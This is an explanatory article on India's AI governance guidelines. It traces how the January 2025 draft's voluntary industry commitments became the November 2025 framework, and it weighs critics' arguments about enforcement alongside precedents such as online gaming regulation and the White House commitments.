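# Voluntary commitments and industry self-regulation in India's AI governance guidelines

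## The January 2025 draft report and its voluntary commitments

The India AI Governance Guidelines ("the guidelines") are the Indian government's main policy document on how companies should manage the risks of artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which is responsible for AI policy, published them on 5 November 2025. The guidelines are not a law, and MeitY relies on existing statutes and, beyond those, on voluntary steps by companies. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) call this "a techno-legal framework supported by voluntary measures", where "techno-legal" means that engineers build legal requirements into a system's design. Much of the voluntary part comes from the "Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development" (the draft report), which a government subcommittee released for comment on 6 January 2025.

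### Background

According to *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Carnegie India, 2024), the European Union had by then adopted comprehensive legislation, China had rules for particular technologies, and the United States had voluntary commitments from companies. In late 2023, the office of India's Principal Scientific Adviser, who advises the prime minister and cabinet on science and technology, formed an Advisory Group on AI governance (Independent Directors Databank, 2025). A subcommittee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, began work on 9 November 2023 to find gaps in the existing rules and recommend a framework suited to India.

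AI companies were already subject to several laws when the draft report appeared. The Information Technology Act 2000 and the criminal code cover malicious deepfakes, the Copyright Act 1957 covers the copying of protected works, and CERT-In, the national cyber agency, issues binding directions on security. Sectoral regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India for banking, add rules for their industries. Parliament had also passed a data protection act in 2023, but it was not yet in force. *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (Rishikaa and Singh, 2025) reports that the subcommittee thought the law on deepfakes was sufficient but was less sure that existing law could deal with bias and discrimination by AI systems.

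MeitY had briefly tried a firmer approach. On 1 March 2024 it issued an advisory that asked platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India. On 15 March it replaced this with a second advisory, which dropped the permission request but still asked platforms to label the output of such models as possibly unreliable. The advisories were not law, but both invoked the due-diligence duties of online platforms under the Information Technology Act, and a platform that neglects those duties can lose its legal immunity for what its users post.

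### The terms of the debate

A voluntary measure is a principle, pledge, standard, code or audit that a company can adopt or ignore without legal penalty. One example is the draft standard for rating the fairness of AI systems from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body. Self-regulation means that companies or their associations set the rules and check their own compliance, as when Infosys and Wipro write their own responsible-AI principles. A transparency report discloses the risks of a company's AI systems and what the company has done about them. For example, a lender might publish how often its credit model wrongly rejected applicants and how it corrected the fault.

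In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to break into a bank's network. Self-certification is a company's declaration that it meets a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, though in the guidelines an outside auditor or standards body validates the declaration.

Amlan Mohanty's *Making AI Self-Regulation Work* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than a dozen anonymous experts, gives the fullest Indian account of these ideas. Mohanty sets five conditions for self-regulation: companies must join freely, courts cannot enforce the rules, breaches carry no civil or criminal penalty, the rules must be flexible, and government and civil society should take part alongside industry. Softer sanctions, such as expulsion from an industry body, are still possible. He counts the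 advisory of 15 March 2024 as part of India's history of AI self-regulation, which is a generous reading, since the advisory invoked platforms' legal duties.

Mohanty had led public policy work for Google in India, disclosed that he consults for organisations that could benefit from his findings, and later joined the committee that wrote the final guidelines. His paper is therefore good evidence of how the people who shaped the policy understood it. It is weaker evidence that the policy works, for which it provides interviews and examples rather than measurements.

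### The fourth recommendation

The fourth of the subcommittee's six recommendations dealt with voluntary commitments from companies. It depended on a new Technical Secretariat, which MeitY would house and staff with its own officials, officers on loan from other departments and regulators, and outside hires. The Secretariat would ask the whole AI industry, including businesses that deploy other companies' systems, for commitments on transparency. It would also ask the companies behind high-capability or widely deployed systems for "baseline commitments".

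Rishikaa and Singh, together with a press report that SFIT Library (2025) reposted, give the main contents:

- disclosure of the purposes for which a company intends its system;
- regular transparency reports, from deployers as well as developers;
- processes to test and monitor the quality of data, the robustness of models and their outcomes;
- red-teaming of models or systems, both internal and external;
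- peer review by qualified third-party experts.

The commitments could vary across sectors. A maker of diagnostic software might promise more evidence of testing than a retailer with a shopping assistant. The subcommittee also wanted transparency from public bodies, and gave law enforcement as its example.

Some of this has a precedent in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of commitments that the Biden administration obtained from leading AI developers, who also promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Where that list mentioned particular models, it covered only generative models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended to keep their promises until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The Indian proposal would also cover much smaller companies, including those that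 built a service on somebody else's model. Rishikaa and Singh complained that the subcommittee had not addressed the needs of small and medium-sized companies.

The Secretariat would begin with what companies already publish. *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'* (Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues, 2025), a joint submission from an Indian law school and a Swiss consultancy, contains the fullest extracts from the draft report. In the extract on transparency, the subcommittee proposed to examine "the adequacy of existing voluntary reports and disclosures", including transparency reports and model cards (short documents that describe a model's uses and limits). This was an easy way to start, but it meant that the first draft of the standard would be based on what companies were already doing.

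The subcommittee advised against making the Secretariat, or the inter-ministerial committee it would serve, a statutory authority yet, saying the decision needed more analysis of gaps and unintended outcomes. The Secretariat would assist companies and bring in expertise from different sectors. It could request reports but would have no legal power to require them. Checking would be left to the red-teamers and peer reviewers whom companies agreed to let in, and to anyone who read the results.

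Under the third recommendation, the Secretariat would keep a database of AI incidents, meaning cases in which a system had caused problems in real use. Public bodies would report first, and private companies would be encouraged to report voluntarily. The subcommittee did not want the database to start as an enforcement tool, because the threat of penalties would discourage reporting.

### Why the subcommittee preferred promises to a law

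The subcommittee's main argument for voluntary commitments was that they would give companies "the requisite flexibility" to choose measures that are "meaningful and implementable", while showing regulators what companies do to govern their systems. Officials who know little about industry practice would probably write poor rules, and Mohanty likewise lists evidence for future regulation among the benefits of self-regulation. But the two aims conflict, because companies that choose what to disclose also control what regulators see, and those with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer.

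The subcommittee also doubted that a conventional "command-and-control" strategy could keep up with the speed and spread of AI, and suggested that technology might help with regulation. Each participant in an AI supply chain could receive a unique and permanent digital identity. Records of their activities, combined with the contracts between them, would then show who was liable for a failure. Fear of liability would lead companies to regulate themselves and to demand good behaviour from their suppliers. The model for this was MeitY's earlier "consent artefacts", electronic records of a person's permission to share data. Dadhich and colleagues objected that consent artefacts were not designed to identify every participant in a supply chain, and warned that forcing them into that role could harm India's existing arrangements for data privacy. The scheme also assumes that somebody can establish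 fault and enforce contracts, so it would rely on the courts more than the word "self-regulation" suggests.

The subcommittee also wanted regulators in health, banking or energy to examine whether current liability rules could handle high-risk AI before new law was added. This was reasonable, but the subcommittee also wrote that high-risk uses may well arise outside tightly regulated sectors, that risks can spill from one sector to another, and that a "baseline framework" for transparency and responsibility across all sectors might therefore be useful. The weakest part of the draft report is its proposal to use voluntary commitments to fill a gap that, by its own account, sectoral law could not be relied on to close.

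The subcommittee argued that risk depends on the context in which people use a system, and that categories based purely on computing power or data may not work well. Yet it reserved the baseline commitments for systems that are highly capable or widely deployed. Of these two criteria, only wide deployment concerns context. A crude screening tool that a few employers use to reject job applicants could do serious harm while meeting neither.

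The subcommittee did not reject legislation, and in another recommendation it proposed a group to suggest measures for the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the Information Technology Act. But that bill had made little visible progress since consultations in 2023, and in January 2025 MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the government was in no hurry to advance it. The subcommittee's reasoning also suited the government's stated aim, which a minister had described to Parliament in December 2024 as an environment in which organisations would follow good practices voluntarily.

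### The consultation

MeitY first gave the public until 27 January 2025 to comment, as Storyboard18 reported in *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*. The ministry later extended the deadline to 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. It received more than 2,500 submissions.

In *The Centre for Internet and Society's comments and recommendations* (Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha, 2025), the Indian research organisation responded directly to the fourth recommendation. It praised the inclusion of public bodies and accepted that the listed measures would make companies' processes easier to understand. But it wanted responsibility as well as transparency, and suggested audits in addition to peer review. Unlike peer reviewers, who can only offer an expert opinion, auditors normally check a company against fixed criteria.

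To show that audits were feasible, the Centre cited its own survey on AI in Indian healthcare, in which 77 per cent of healthcare institutions and 64 per cent of technology companies reported auditing or evaluating their data privacy and security measures. These figures suggest that such reviews are already common, but they do not show that anyone was auditing the AI models themselves for accuracy or bias, which is harder.

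The Centre raised two further concerns. It asked for risk assessment before deployment, because an incident database records harm after the event. It also warned that staffing the Secretariat with industry experts could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the body that oversees it. Its proposed safeguards included a cap on these experts' share of the posts and full disclosure of their affiliations. The risk of capture matters more under a voluntary scheme than it might elsewhere, because the Secretariat would negotiate the commitments as well as read the reports.

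Dadhich and colleagues doubted that companies could keep some of the promises. They thought the subcommittee had not allowed for the fact that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. They suggested compiling voluntary commitments from countries at a similar stage of AI development, as a guide to what is feasible. The objection applies more to explaining individual decisions than to other commitments. A company can still state an opaque system's intended purpose, check its data and let outsiders test it by attacking it.

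Outside the formal submissions, the legal scholar Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, welcomed much of the draft report but argued that relying on voluntary commitments could dilute the rest of it. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) proposed that a product's potential damage should determine whether voluntary or state rules apply, regardless of whether the product is called AI. Under this approach, an aircraft navigation system would need the same advanced review as other aviation technology.

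Industry was friendlier to the draft report. The US-India Strategic Partnership Forum, a business body, wrote in its 2025 briefing on the draft that there was a "pressing need" for governance mechanisms. The best evidence of industry opinion on the commitments comes from Mohanty's interviews, in which executives broadly favoured self-regulation, with additional rules where high-risk uses required them. Some would participate only if the frameworks were purely voluntary and unenforceable. They feared that model cards could expose trade secrets or create security weaknesses, and they complained of "commitment fatigue" from the number of pledges governments around the world were asking them to sign.

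Mohanty's interviewees disagreed most sharply about whether voluntary rules should cover high-risk systems. Some wanted to confine the rules to low-risk uses, where a failed experiment does less damage and good practice can develop gradually. Others replied that responsible-AI practices already cover low-risk uses, that reputation gives companies a stronger reason to comply when the stakes are high, and that regulators can learn from voluntary efforts whether a binding rule is necessary. The subcommittee's baseline commitments for the most capable and widely used systems are closer to the second position, which leaves the public bearing the risk while regulators learn.

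On 15 April 2025 the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras launched Mohanty's paper, with remarks from Ravindran and Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official. A roundtable of officials, companies, academics and civil society groups then discussed how to put a set of voluntary commitments into practice, according to CeRAI's *Making AI Self-Regulation Work in India*. In July MeitY formed a drafting committee, again under Ravindran, to review the public comments and write the final text.

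The Centre for Internet & Society got half of what it had asked for, because the final guidelines include audits but make them voluntary. In December 2025 the government confirmed through its press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), that the guidelines create no statutory independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies. It responded to calls for firmer control of high-risk systems by saying that sectoral regulators remain responsible for enforcement within their own mandates, although the subcommittee had warned in January 2025 that the risks might extend beyond those mandates.

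## What the November 2025 guidelines ask companies to do voluntarily

When MeitY released the final guidelines, its secretary, S. Krishnan, said the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation at this stage and would strengthen existing laws instead, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines With Deliberate Focus On Enabling Innovation* (2025). Most of what the guidelines add for companies is therefore voluntary.

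The drafting committee writes that voluntary measures usually take the form of industry codes, technical standards and self-certifications. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* lists their essential features as "optionality, flexibility, adaptability, and lack of legal enforceability or punitive action". This is close to the definition in Mohanty's April 2025 paper, which the committee cites. But it leaves out his condition that government and civil society take part alongside industry, so a code written by a few companies alone would qualify. Mohanty also presents self-regulation as a complete approach rather than a forerunner of law, while the committee calls voluntary compliance a first step that binding enforcement may follow.

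In Part 4 of the guidelines, the committee gives industry six pieces of advice, addressed to "any person involved in developing or deploying AI systems in India" regardless of company size. Two are to comply with the law and to demonstrate compliance when a regulator asks. The other four are to adopt voluntary principles, codes and standards, to create a grievance channel, to publish transparency reports, and to explore technical tools such as automated bias detection.

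### Types of measure and levels of risk

An annex to the guidelines describes four types of voluntary measure:

- Principles are non-binding statements on responsible AI that an organisation adopts for itself. The example is a playbook for developers from NASSCOM, the association of India's technology companies.
- Technical standards come from standards bodies. The examples are the Telecommunication Engineering Centre's standard for rating fairness and a list from the Bureau of Indian Standards.
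- Voluntary commitments are collective pledges, which typically require signatories to disclose what they have done to keep them. The example is the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 countries adopted.
- Audits are self-assessments or outside reviews, whose results reach the public or regulators as certification marks. Here the committee names only fields (telecoms, education, health and law) and no existing scheme.

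Mohanty included the first three types and estimated how much pressure each puts on companies. He rated the pressure as low for principles and low to medium for commitments. For standards, he thought it depends on the issuer, with a standard from the Reserve Bank carrying more weight than one from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre. By his measure, the committee chose a weak example. The Bureau's list has 26 published standards, all Indian versions of international ones, but many cover vocabulary, concepts or general guidance, which give an auditor little to check compliance against.

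The Hiroshima code has had a reporting framework since February 2025, which offers some evidence of how companies disclose information under a voluntary pledge. Brookings, an American research institution, found that the framework's design makes it hard to compare companies and leaves unclear what the reports are for and who should read them. The Indian committee asks that evidence from voluntary measures be in a format that regulators and ordinary users can understand, but provides no template, so the same problem is likely to arise.

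The committee also wants voluntary measures to be proportionate to risk. Low-risk uses "may require only basic commitments", such as transparency reports and grievance channels, while high-risk uses in areas like health and finance may need additional safeguards. The committee does not list those safeguards there, but elsewhere it recommends human review at critical decision points, with regular testing and audit trails in critical sectors. For high-speed algorithmic trading, where people are too slow to intervene, it suggests automatic circuit breakers.

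A company cannot yet look up which group it belongs to, because the framework for classifying risks is still an item on the committee's action plan. Mohanty had put such a framework first among his recommendations. He had also written that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI would probably need binding rules, but the committee did not adopt this exception.

In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, told the upper house of Parliament that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment" of high-risk systems (Lokmat Times, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment*, 2025). Such a restriction is hard to find in the text. The guidelines give no official the power to stop a deployment, so any restriction has to come from existing law. The committee also advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless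 they consider them necessary.

### The six accountability mechanisms

Courts cannot enforce a voluntary framework, so the committee proposes six ways to make companies "feel meaningful pressure to comply". All six come from Mohanty's paper, mostly in shortened form. Because Mohanty sat on the committee, the paper is not independent support for the list. The guidelines attach no penalty to any of the six, so a company that fails to comply faces consequences only through its reputation or another law.

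In a transparency report, a company publishes "red-teaming results, impact assessments, or risk mitigation steps" for the public and its peers to check. Mohanty had joined these three items with "and", but the committee used "or", which allows a company to publish only the most flattering one. He had also suggested that industry bodies send regulators periodic reports on whole sectors, and that the AI Safety Institute, a government body for research and testing, compare companies' reports. The committee gives the institute only the general task of updating policymakers on industry compliance. A company that publishes nothing risks harming its reputation only if someone notices.

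In self-certification, auditors or standards bodies do the checking. Mohanty specified independent auditors and cited the gaming industry, which already uses them, but the committee dropped the word "independent". The public may see only a certification mark, not the test results. A company that fails would presumably not receive the mark, but could still sell the product.

A company can also change its internal policies, which the committee takes to mean writing its commitments into its terms of service. The company checks its own compliance, and the terms serve as the disclosure. These commitments may have more legal force than they seem to, because users can sometimes sue over broken terms, and the Consumer Protection Act 2019 covers misleading claims and deficient service. But the company writes the terms and can change them. Mohanty's version also included internal governance rules and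 operating procedures, which users would not normally see.

In committee hearings, regulators or parliamentary bodies question companies about their voluntary efforts. This is the only mechanism that explicitly has public officials check those efforts, and what they learn depends on what they ask. The committee does not say who should call the hearings or how often. A company that performs badly might get bad press or persuade a regulator that it needs to write rules. Mohanty reports that MeitY and the Reserve Bank have particular authority because they can use their legal powers if needed. A bank therefore has more reason to prepare for a hearing than a company that no sectoral regulator supervises.

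In peer monitoring, competitors and civil society groups watch companies and report violations, but the committee does not say to whom. The planned national database of AI incidents would take reports from individuals and organisations but, as in the draft report, without the threat of penalties. Outsiders also see only how a product behaves, so a rival can notice a chatbot giving dangerous advice but not how a bank's model weighs an applicant's address.

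Techno-legal measures build compliance into the system. The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, an Indian system for sharing personal data that relies on electronic consent tokens. Software can check for valid consent, refuse a request that lacks it, and keep records for an auditor. This is the only one of the six measures that can prevent a violation, but it works best for rules that engineers can state precisely, so it suits consent better than fairness. The committee acknowledges that the architecture can do little about a model's effects after training, and that privacy tools can reduce performance on some benchmarks.

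### The incentives

The guidelines offer four incentives for companies that adopt voluntary measures. Companies with safeguards could enter regulatory sandboxes, where they test products under relaxed rules. The government could recognise them publicly through certifications, ratings or endorsements. They could receive technical assistance, toolkits and playbooks. Companies that innovate responsibly could also receive venture capital.

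These incentives match the regulatory, reputational, technical and financial ones in Mohanty's paper, but the committee weakened the financial incentive, which he had called arguably the most important. He suggested writing voluntary commitments into public procurement contracts and requiring companies to take part if they want grants under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI funding programme. Of his financial proposals, the committee kept only the one about venture capital. This is an odd choice, because the government awards its own contracts and grants, while private investors control most venture capital.

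The committee did not suggest attaching safety conditions to the government's AI subsidies, though these gave the government considerable bargaining power. By August 2025 the Mission was offering more than 38,000 graphics processors (the chips that train and run AI models) at subsidised rates, and it had agreed to cover up to a quarter of the computing costs of four start-ups building Indian models. The committee's closest proposal, in its chapter on infrastructure, was tax rebates on "certified solutions" to help small businesses adopt AI.

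One argument for the committee's restraint is that a start-up that cannot afford computing power without a subsidy has little real choice about the conditions, so the measure would be voluntary mainly in name. Mohanty's own first condition for self-regulation is that companies join without coercion, although he considers incentives compatible with it. The argument is weaker for large suppliers bidding for government work, because they can find other customers.

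The sandboxes may be the most valuable of the four incentives, since the committee would grant participants "reasonable legal immunities". In return, participants would have to publish what they tested, which guardrails they applied and what risks they observed. This requirement is more specific than anything in the advice on transparency reports. But the action plan schedules voluntary frameworks for the short term and pilot sandboxes for the medium term, so companies would adopt the frameworks before they could benefit from the sandboxes.

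Mohanty also warned that incentives become harder to design as the number of companies grows, and reported a suggestion to start with a few large "anchor" firms. The committee addressed everyone who develops or deploys AI in India and did not choose a group to start with.

### Requests and obligations

The committee is inconsistent about how voluntary some of its measures are. In its section on risk, it treats grievance channels as a basic commitment for low-risk uses. In its section on accountability, it writes that organisations "should" establish them, in several languages and with reasonable response times, as part of their "accountability obligations", but it ends the section with recommendations that include an instruction to "mandate" them. In Part 4, it lists them among the things by which companies "should be guided".

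The guidelines are also inconsistent about transparency reports. They describe them as a voluntary mechanism in one passage, but in another as an example of the obligations that the government should "impose" on companies in proportion to their function and the risk of harm.

The committee was most likely writing for two audiences. Part 4 lists what companies should do now, and the recommendations advise the government on what it might require later. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) cautiously reads Part 4 as non-binding and says companies are "encouraged" to set up grievance channels. A company's lawyers would probably agree, but a consumer who read only the recommendations could reasonably think grievance channels were compulsory.

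The advice on transparency reports also contains a large exception. If the reports include sensitive or proprietary information, companies should share them confidentially with the relevant regulators. This addresses the concern of executives who told Mohanty that disclosure could expose trade secrets, and it may persuade companies to tell a regulator things they would never publish. However, the committee refers to "the reports" rather than the sensitive passages in them, so a company could withhold a whole report from the public because of one paragraph, removing the public and peer scrutiny that the mechanism depends on. The arrangement also works better in banking, where the regulator is obvious, than for a general-purpose chatbot.

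### Changes from the draft report

The subcommittee had wanted companies to commit to red-teaming. In the final guidelines, red-teaming appears mainly as a source of results to publish, and the advice to industry does not mention it. The glossary uses a cybersecurity definition, describing it as a simulated attack that assesses "the security capability of the information system and organization". This clearly covers an attempt to steal a bank's loan files, but it is a poor fit for attempts to make the bank's credit model discriminate or to make a chatbot give instructions for a crime, which are routine in AI testing.

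The final guidelines also changed the draft's peer review by qualified outside experts. Third-party audits remain an option, but the "peers" in the final list of mechanisms are competitors and civil society groups observing from outside. The guidelines no longer specifically ask companies to disclose the intended purpose of their systems. They also drop the Technical Secretariat, which was to seek commitments from industry. The AI Safety Institute would advise companies on voluntary efforts, but the committee gave no body the job of obtaining commitments from them.

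The largest omission from the final text is the draft's set of baseline commitments for highly capable or widely deployed systems, and the committee does not explain why it left them out. The change fits its stated preference for governing uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and it removes the draft's awkward test of capability and reach. But the developer of a general-purpose model may serve hospitals, banks and schools at once, and no single sectoral regulator is responsible for the model. The committee itself names loss of control over AI systems as one of six main categories of risk. The Hiroshima code is aimed at these developers, but the committee cites it only as an example and does not ask anyone to sign it.

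In February 2026, several leading AI developers and Indian companies including Sarvam and BharatGen made the "New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* lists two commitments: to produce anonymised insights into how people use AI, and to strengthen the evaluation of the companies' systems across languages and contexts. The second could expose failures in Indian languages that tests in English miss. But neither commits the companies to red-team a model or publish its risks.

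### A hypothetical lender

Suppose an Indian bank uses an AI model to score loan applications, and the model rejects applicants from some rural districts more often than their repayment records justify. The legal duties in the table come from the guidelines' summary of existing law, and the requests come from the committee's advice on voluntary measures.

| Matter | What the law already requires | What the guidelines only request |
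|---|---|---|
| Applicants' data | Obtain consent and respect limits on use, once these duties under the 2023 data protection act take effect | Explore privacy-enhancing tools |
| Credit decisions | Meet the Reserve Bank's digital lending rules on transparency, consent and accountability in automated decisions | Explore algorithmic audits and automated bias detection |
| Security | Keep a board-approved cyber policy, monitor systems continuously, and retain logs for 180 days | Publish red-teaming results, or another item from the list for transparency reports |
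| Incidents | Report cybersecurity incidents to CERT-In within six hours | Report harm from the model to the planned national database |
| Public statements | Avoid misleading advertisements and unfair trade practices | Publish a report on the risk of harm to individuals and society in India |
| Complaints | Answer to the Reserve Bank, which handles grievances in its sector | Open an accessible channel for complaints about harm from AI |

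The bank would have to report a hack of its scoring system within six hours, but if its own analysts found the rural bias, the guidelines would only encourage it to report the bias to the incident database. It could correct the model without disclosing the bias, and the applicants it had wrongly rejected might never find out. If it did describe the bias in a transparency report, it could treat the report as proprietary and send it only to the Reserve Bank.

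The law may cover AI credit scoring sooner than other cases. The drafting committee expects the digital lending rules to add disclosure duties and fairness audits for it. In August 2025, a Reserve Bank committee proposed that lenders adopt board-approved AI policies, oversee their AI vendors and report AI failures, including bias, through a tiered system. It also recommended tolerance for first-time or one-off errors. The drafting committee noted this advice but stressed that "rule of law is paramount".

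Even without new rules, a regulator already supervises the bank's lending and can demand answers. The committee would give the same voluntary advice to an employer that used a similar model to reject job applicants. The annex lists discrimination laws that might apply to hiring, including those on disability and caste, but names no recruitment regulator to which the employer could send a confidential report.

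## Whether voluntary commitments work without enforcement

Critics of the guidelines object mainly to the lack of enforcement. A company gets most of the good publicity from a pledge when it signs, but bears the cost of keeping it for years. If breaking the pledge carries no penalty, the company can promise little, report selectively or withdraw. For example, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants could promise "fairness" without defining it, test for bias by sex, caste and disability, and publish only the best result. If a rival then won customers with a cheaper, untested product, the firm could drop the pledge. Employers could not compare the two products without a common reporting format, and nobody outside the firm would know what it had left out unless some body checked.

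Even companies that intend to keep their commitments can fail. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that some measures need coordinated action along a supply chain, which is hard for one company to bring about. They also warn that a pledge can create the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing. Such a pledge may do harm by reassuring officials who might otherwise have intervened.

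### The critics

Two weeks after MeitY published the guidelines, Amber Sinha's *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (2025) called them "conspicuously light on accountability and liability questions". The drafting committee had concluded that existing laws could deal with many AI risks and that the main problem was a lack of predictable and timely enforcement. Sinha argues that the committee then offered nothing of substance on enforcement beyond telling regulators to be vigilant. This is a little harsh, since the committee proposed six accountability mechanisms, but none of them gives a regulator more staff, stronger powers or a deadline.

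Shefali Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, is more constructive and sets out five conditions under which voluntary commitments might succeed:

- a competitive market, so that customers can leave a careless company;
- a shared commitment to put social goals ahead of speed and scale;
- a broad method of assessing risk, supported by mandatory and public incident reporting;
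- strong disclosure requirements, with independent audits and oversight of the auditors;
- a way for people whom AI has harmed to obtain redress.

Malhotra doubts that India meets the first condition, because a study by the Competition Commission of India found that a few large companies dominate several levels of the AI market. Malhotra also expects careful companies to bear the costs of compliance while careless ones avoid them. The conditions are sensible, but they include mandatory incident reporting and disclosure requirements, which are regulation, so meeting them would largely replace the voluntary approach.

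### Indian precedents

Malhotra also argues that India's history gives little reason to trust industry to regulate itself, and cites the Medical Council of India and the Satyam and Nirav Modi scandals. All three cases arose under binding regulation rather than a voluntary code. The Medical Council was a statutory body with legal power over doctors and medical colleges, and Parliament replaced it after corruption scandals. Satyam was a listed software company subject to company law, securities rules and compulsory audits, and its chairman admitted in 2009 to falsifying its accounts. Indian authorities accuse Nirav Modi, a jeweller, of defrauding Punjab National Bank, a state-owned bank supervised by the Reserve Bank.

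The Medical Council comes closest to self-regulation, because doctors dominated the body that regulated them. Satyam is relevant to the narrower issue of self-certification, because its auditors approved false accounts for years while the company paid them. But all three are mainly failures of binding rules, so they are stronger evidence for better enforcement in general than against voluntary measures.

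Online gaming, which MeitY oversaw, is a better comparison. In April 2023 the ministry amended its rules for online platforms to create what the National Law Review called a "light-touch, co-regulatory framework" for real-money games. MeitY would designate self-regulatory bodies to decide which games were permissible.

The scheme never operated. *What India's new regulations mean for online gaming* (Khanna and Shende, 2025) reports that three bodies applied. By late 2023, MeitY had not decided on any of them. News reports at the time described government concern that major gaming companies would heavily influence the bodies. In March 2025, MeitY told the Madras High Court that the gaming provisions were unenforceable because it had not yet designated a self-regulatory body (Agrawal, 2025, *'Online gaming rules are not enforceable', govt tells court*).

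In August 2025 Parliament banned all online real-money games, whether of skill or chance. Anyone who offers them faces up to three years in prison and a fine of 10 million rupees (about $113,000). The government had not consulted the public or the industry, which had more than 90 million paying users. Major operators stopped offering real-money games within weeks, and several companies challenged the law in court. MeitY issued the detailed rules on 22 April 2026, to take effect on 1 May (Khaitan & Co, 2026).

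Nobody tried self-regulation in gaming, so it can't be said to have failed there. The preamble to the 2025 Act gives other reasons for the ban: addictive game design, fraud and money laundering, aggressive advertising, and offshore operators beyond the reach of individual states. The gaming scheme was also stricter on paper than the AI guidelines, since it rested on binding rules and the ministry had to approve whoever did the checking.

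Even so, the case should worry both sides of the AI debate. For more than two years, neither an industry body nor MeitY applied the rules, while the harms that Parliament later cited continued. Companies that had welcomed light regulation ended up facing a ban. When MeitY had to approve industry bodies, it reportedly feared industry influence, the same concern that the Centre for Internet & Society later raised about the AI Secretariat.

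### The case for voluntary measures

Mohanty defends self-regulation in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, Murali Krishnan's 2025 report for the German broadcaster DW. He says it "allows developers more freedom to innovate while managing AI risks responsibly", unlike the strict obligations in the European Union's AI Act.

Yash Shah, who runs a software company, told DW that a financial start-up in Bengaluru could deploy an AI underwriting model faster under India's voluntary safeguards than under the EU's mandatory risk classification. This is probably true, and a small company with little money may not survive a long assessment. But the model's mistakes would harm people outside the company, the applicants it wrongly rejects. The supporters DW quotes are two software executives and a lead author of the guidelines, and none of them gives figures for what binding rules would cost.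 In the same report, Pawan Duggal, a cybersecurity lawyer, replied that companies face no legal consequences for ignoring the guidelines and called for a dedicated AI law.

At the launch, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, defended India's choice to encourage innovation while it studied other countries' approaches (Mandal, Neema and Jain, 2025, *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines*). He added that if a need for legislation arose, "the government will not be found wanting" (Aryan, 2025, *Centre's primary focus is to ensure AI innovation*). In December he said that India already had many laws and that he preferred to avoid new ones unless "absolutely necessary" (The Week, 2025, *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*).

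Waiting has advantages, since India can learn from the EU's mistakes and a bad law is hard to repeal. Whether waiting was wise depends on how quickly the government notices harm and responds. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported that by July 2026 S. Krishnan himself thought the time had probably come for separate legislation.

The best argument for the voluntary measures is that existing law still applies alongside them. A company that uses AI to commit fraud or mislead consumers breaks the law, whatever it has pledged. The government's response to deepfakes also shows that it can act quickly under an existing statute. In February 2026 it amended the rules under the Information Technology Act to require platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours when a court or competent authority flags it. That requirement is binding, however,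 so it is evidence for existing law rather than for voluntary measures.

Deepfakes are also unusually easy to police because victims can often see what was done to them, whereas an applicant who loses a loan or a job to a biased model usually cannot see the bias. Existing law helps such applicants only if a regulator learns of the bias, and under the guidelines the regulator may depend on voluntary disclosure for that. The law must also be in force and enforceable. In December 2025 S. Krishnan cited the data protection act as an example of a law that could handle AI, but its main duties on companies had not yet taken effect. MeitY could not enforce the gaming rules, which were also existing law, because of its own inaction. The committee was right to warn about timely enforcement, but this problem weakens its case for relying on existing law.

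### Scores for the White House commitments

The most detailed measurement of a voluntary AI scheme comes from the United States. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the White House's 2023 commitments. Fifteen signed that year, and Apple signed in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had used external red-teamers, and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

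OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent. The paper gives the average as 54 per cent in its abstract and 53.3 per cent in its results. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in the first round in July 2023 also scored much higher than those that signed in September. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what these companies would have done anyway.

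Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average in the abstract is 17 per cent. (The results section gives 22.9 per cent, which is too high if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got full marks.) Companies averaged 34.4 per cent on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for instance by paying rewards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with the government.

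By contrast, all 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. The highest average, 92.2 per cent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no models that generate either.

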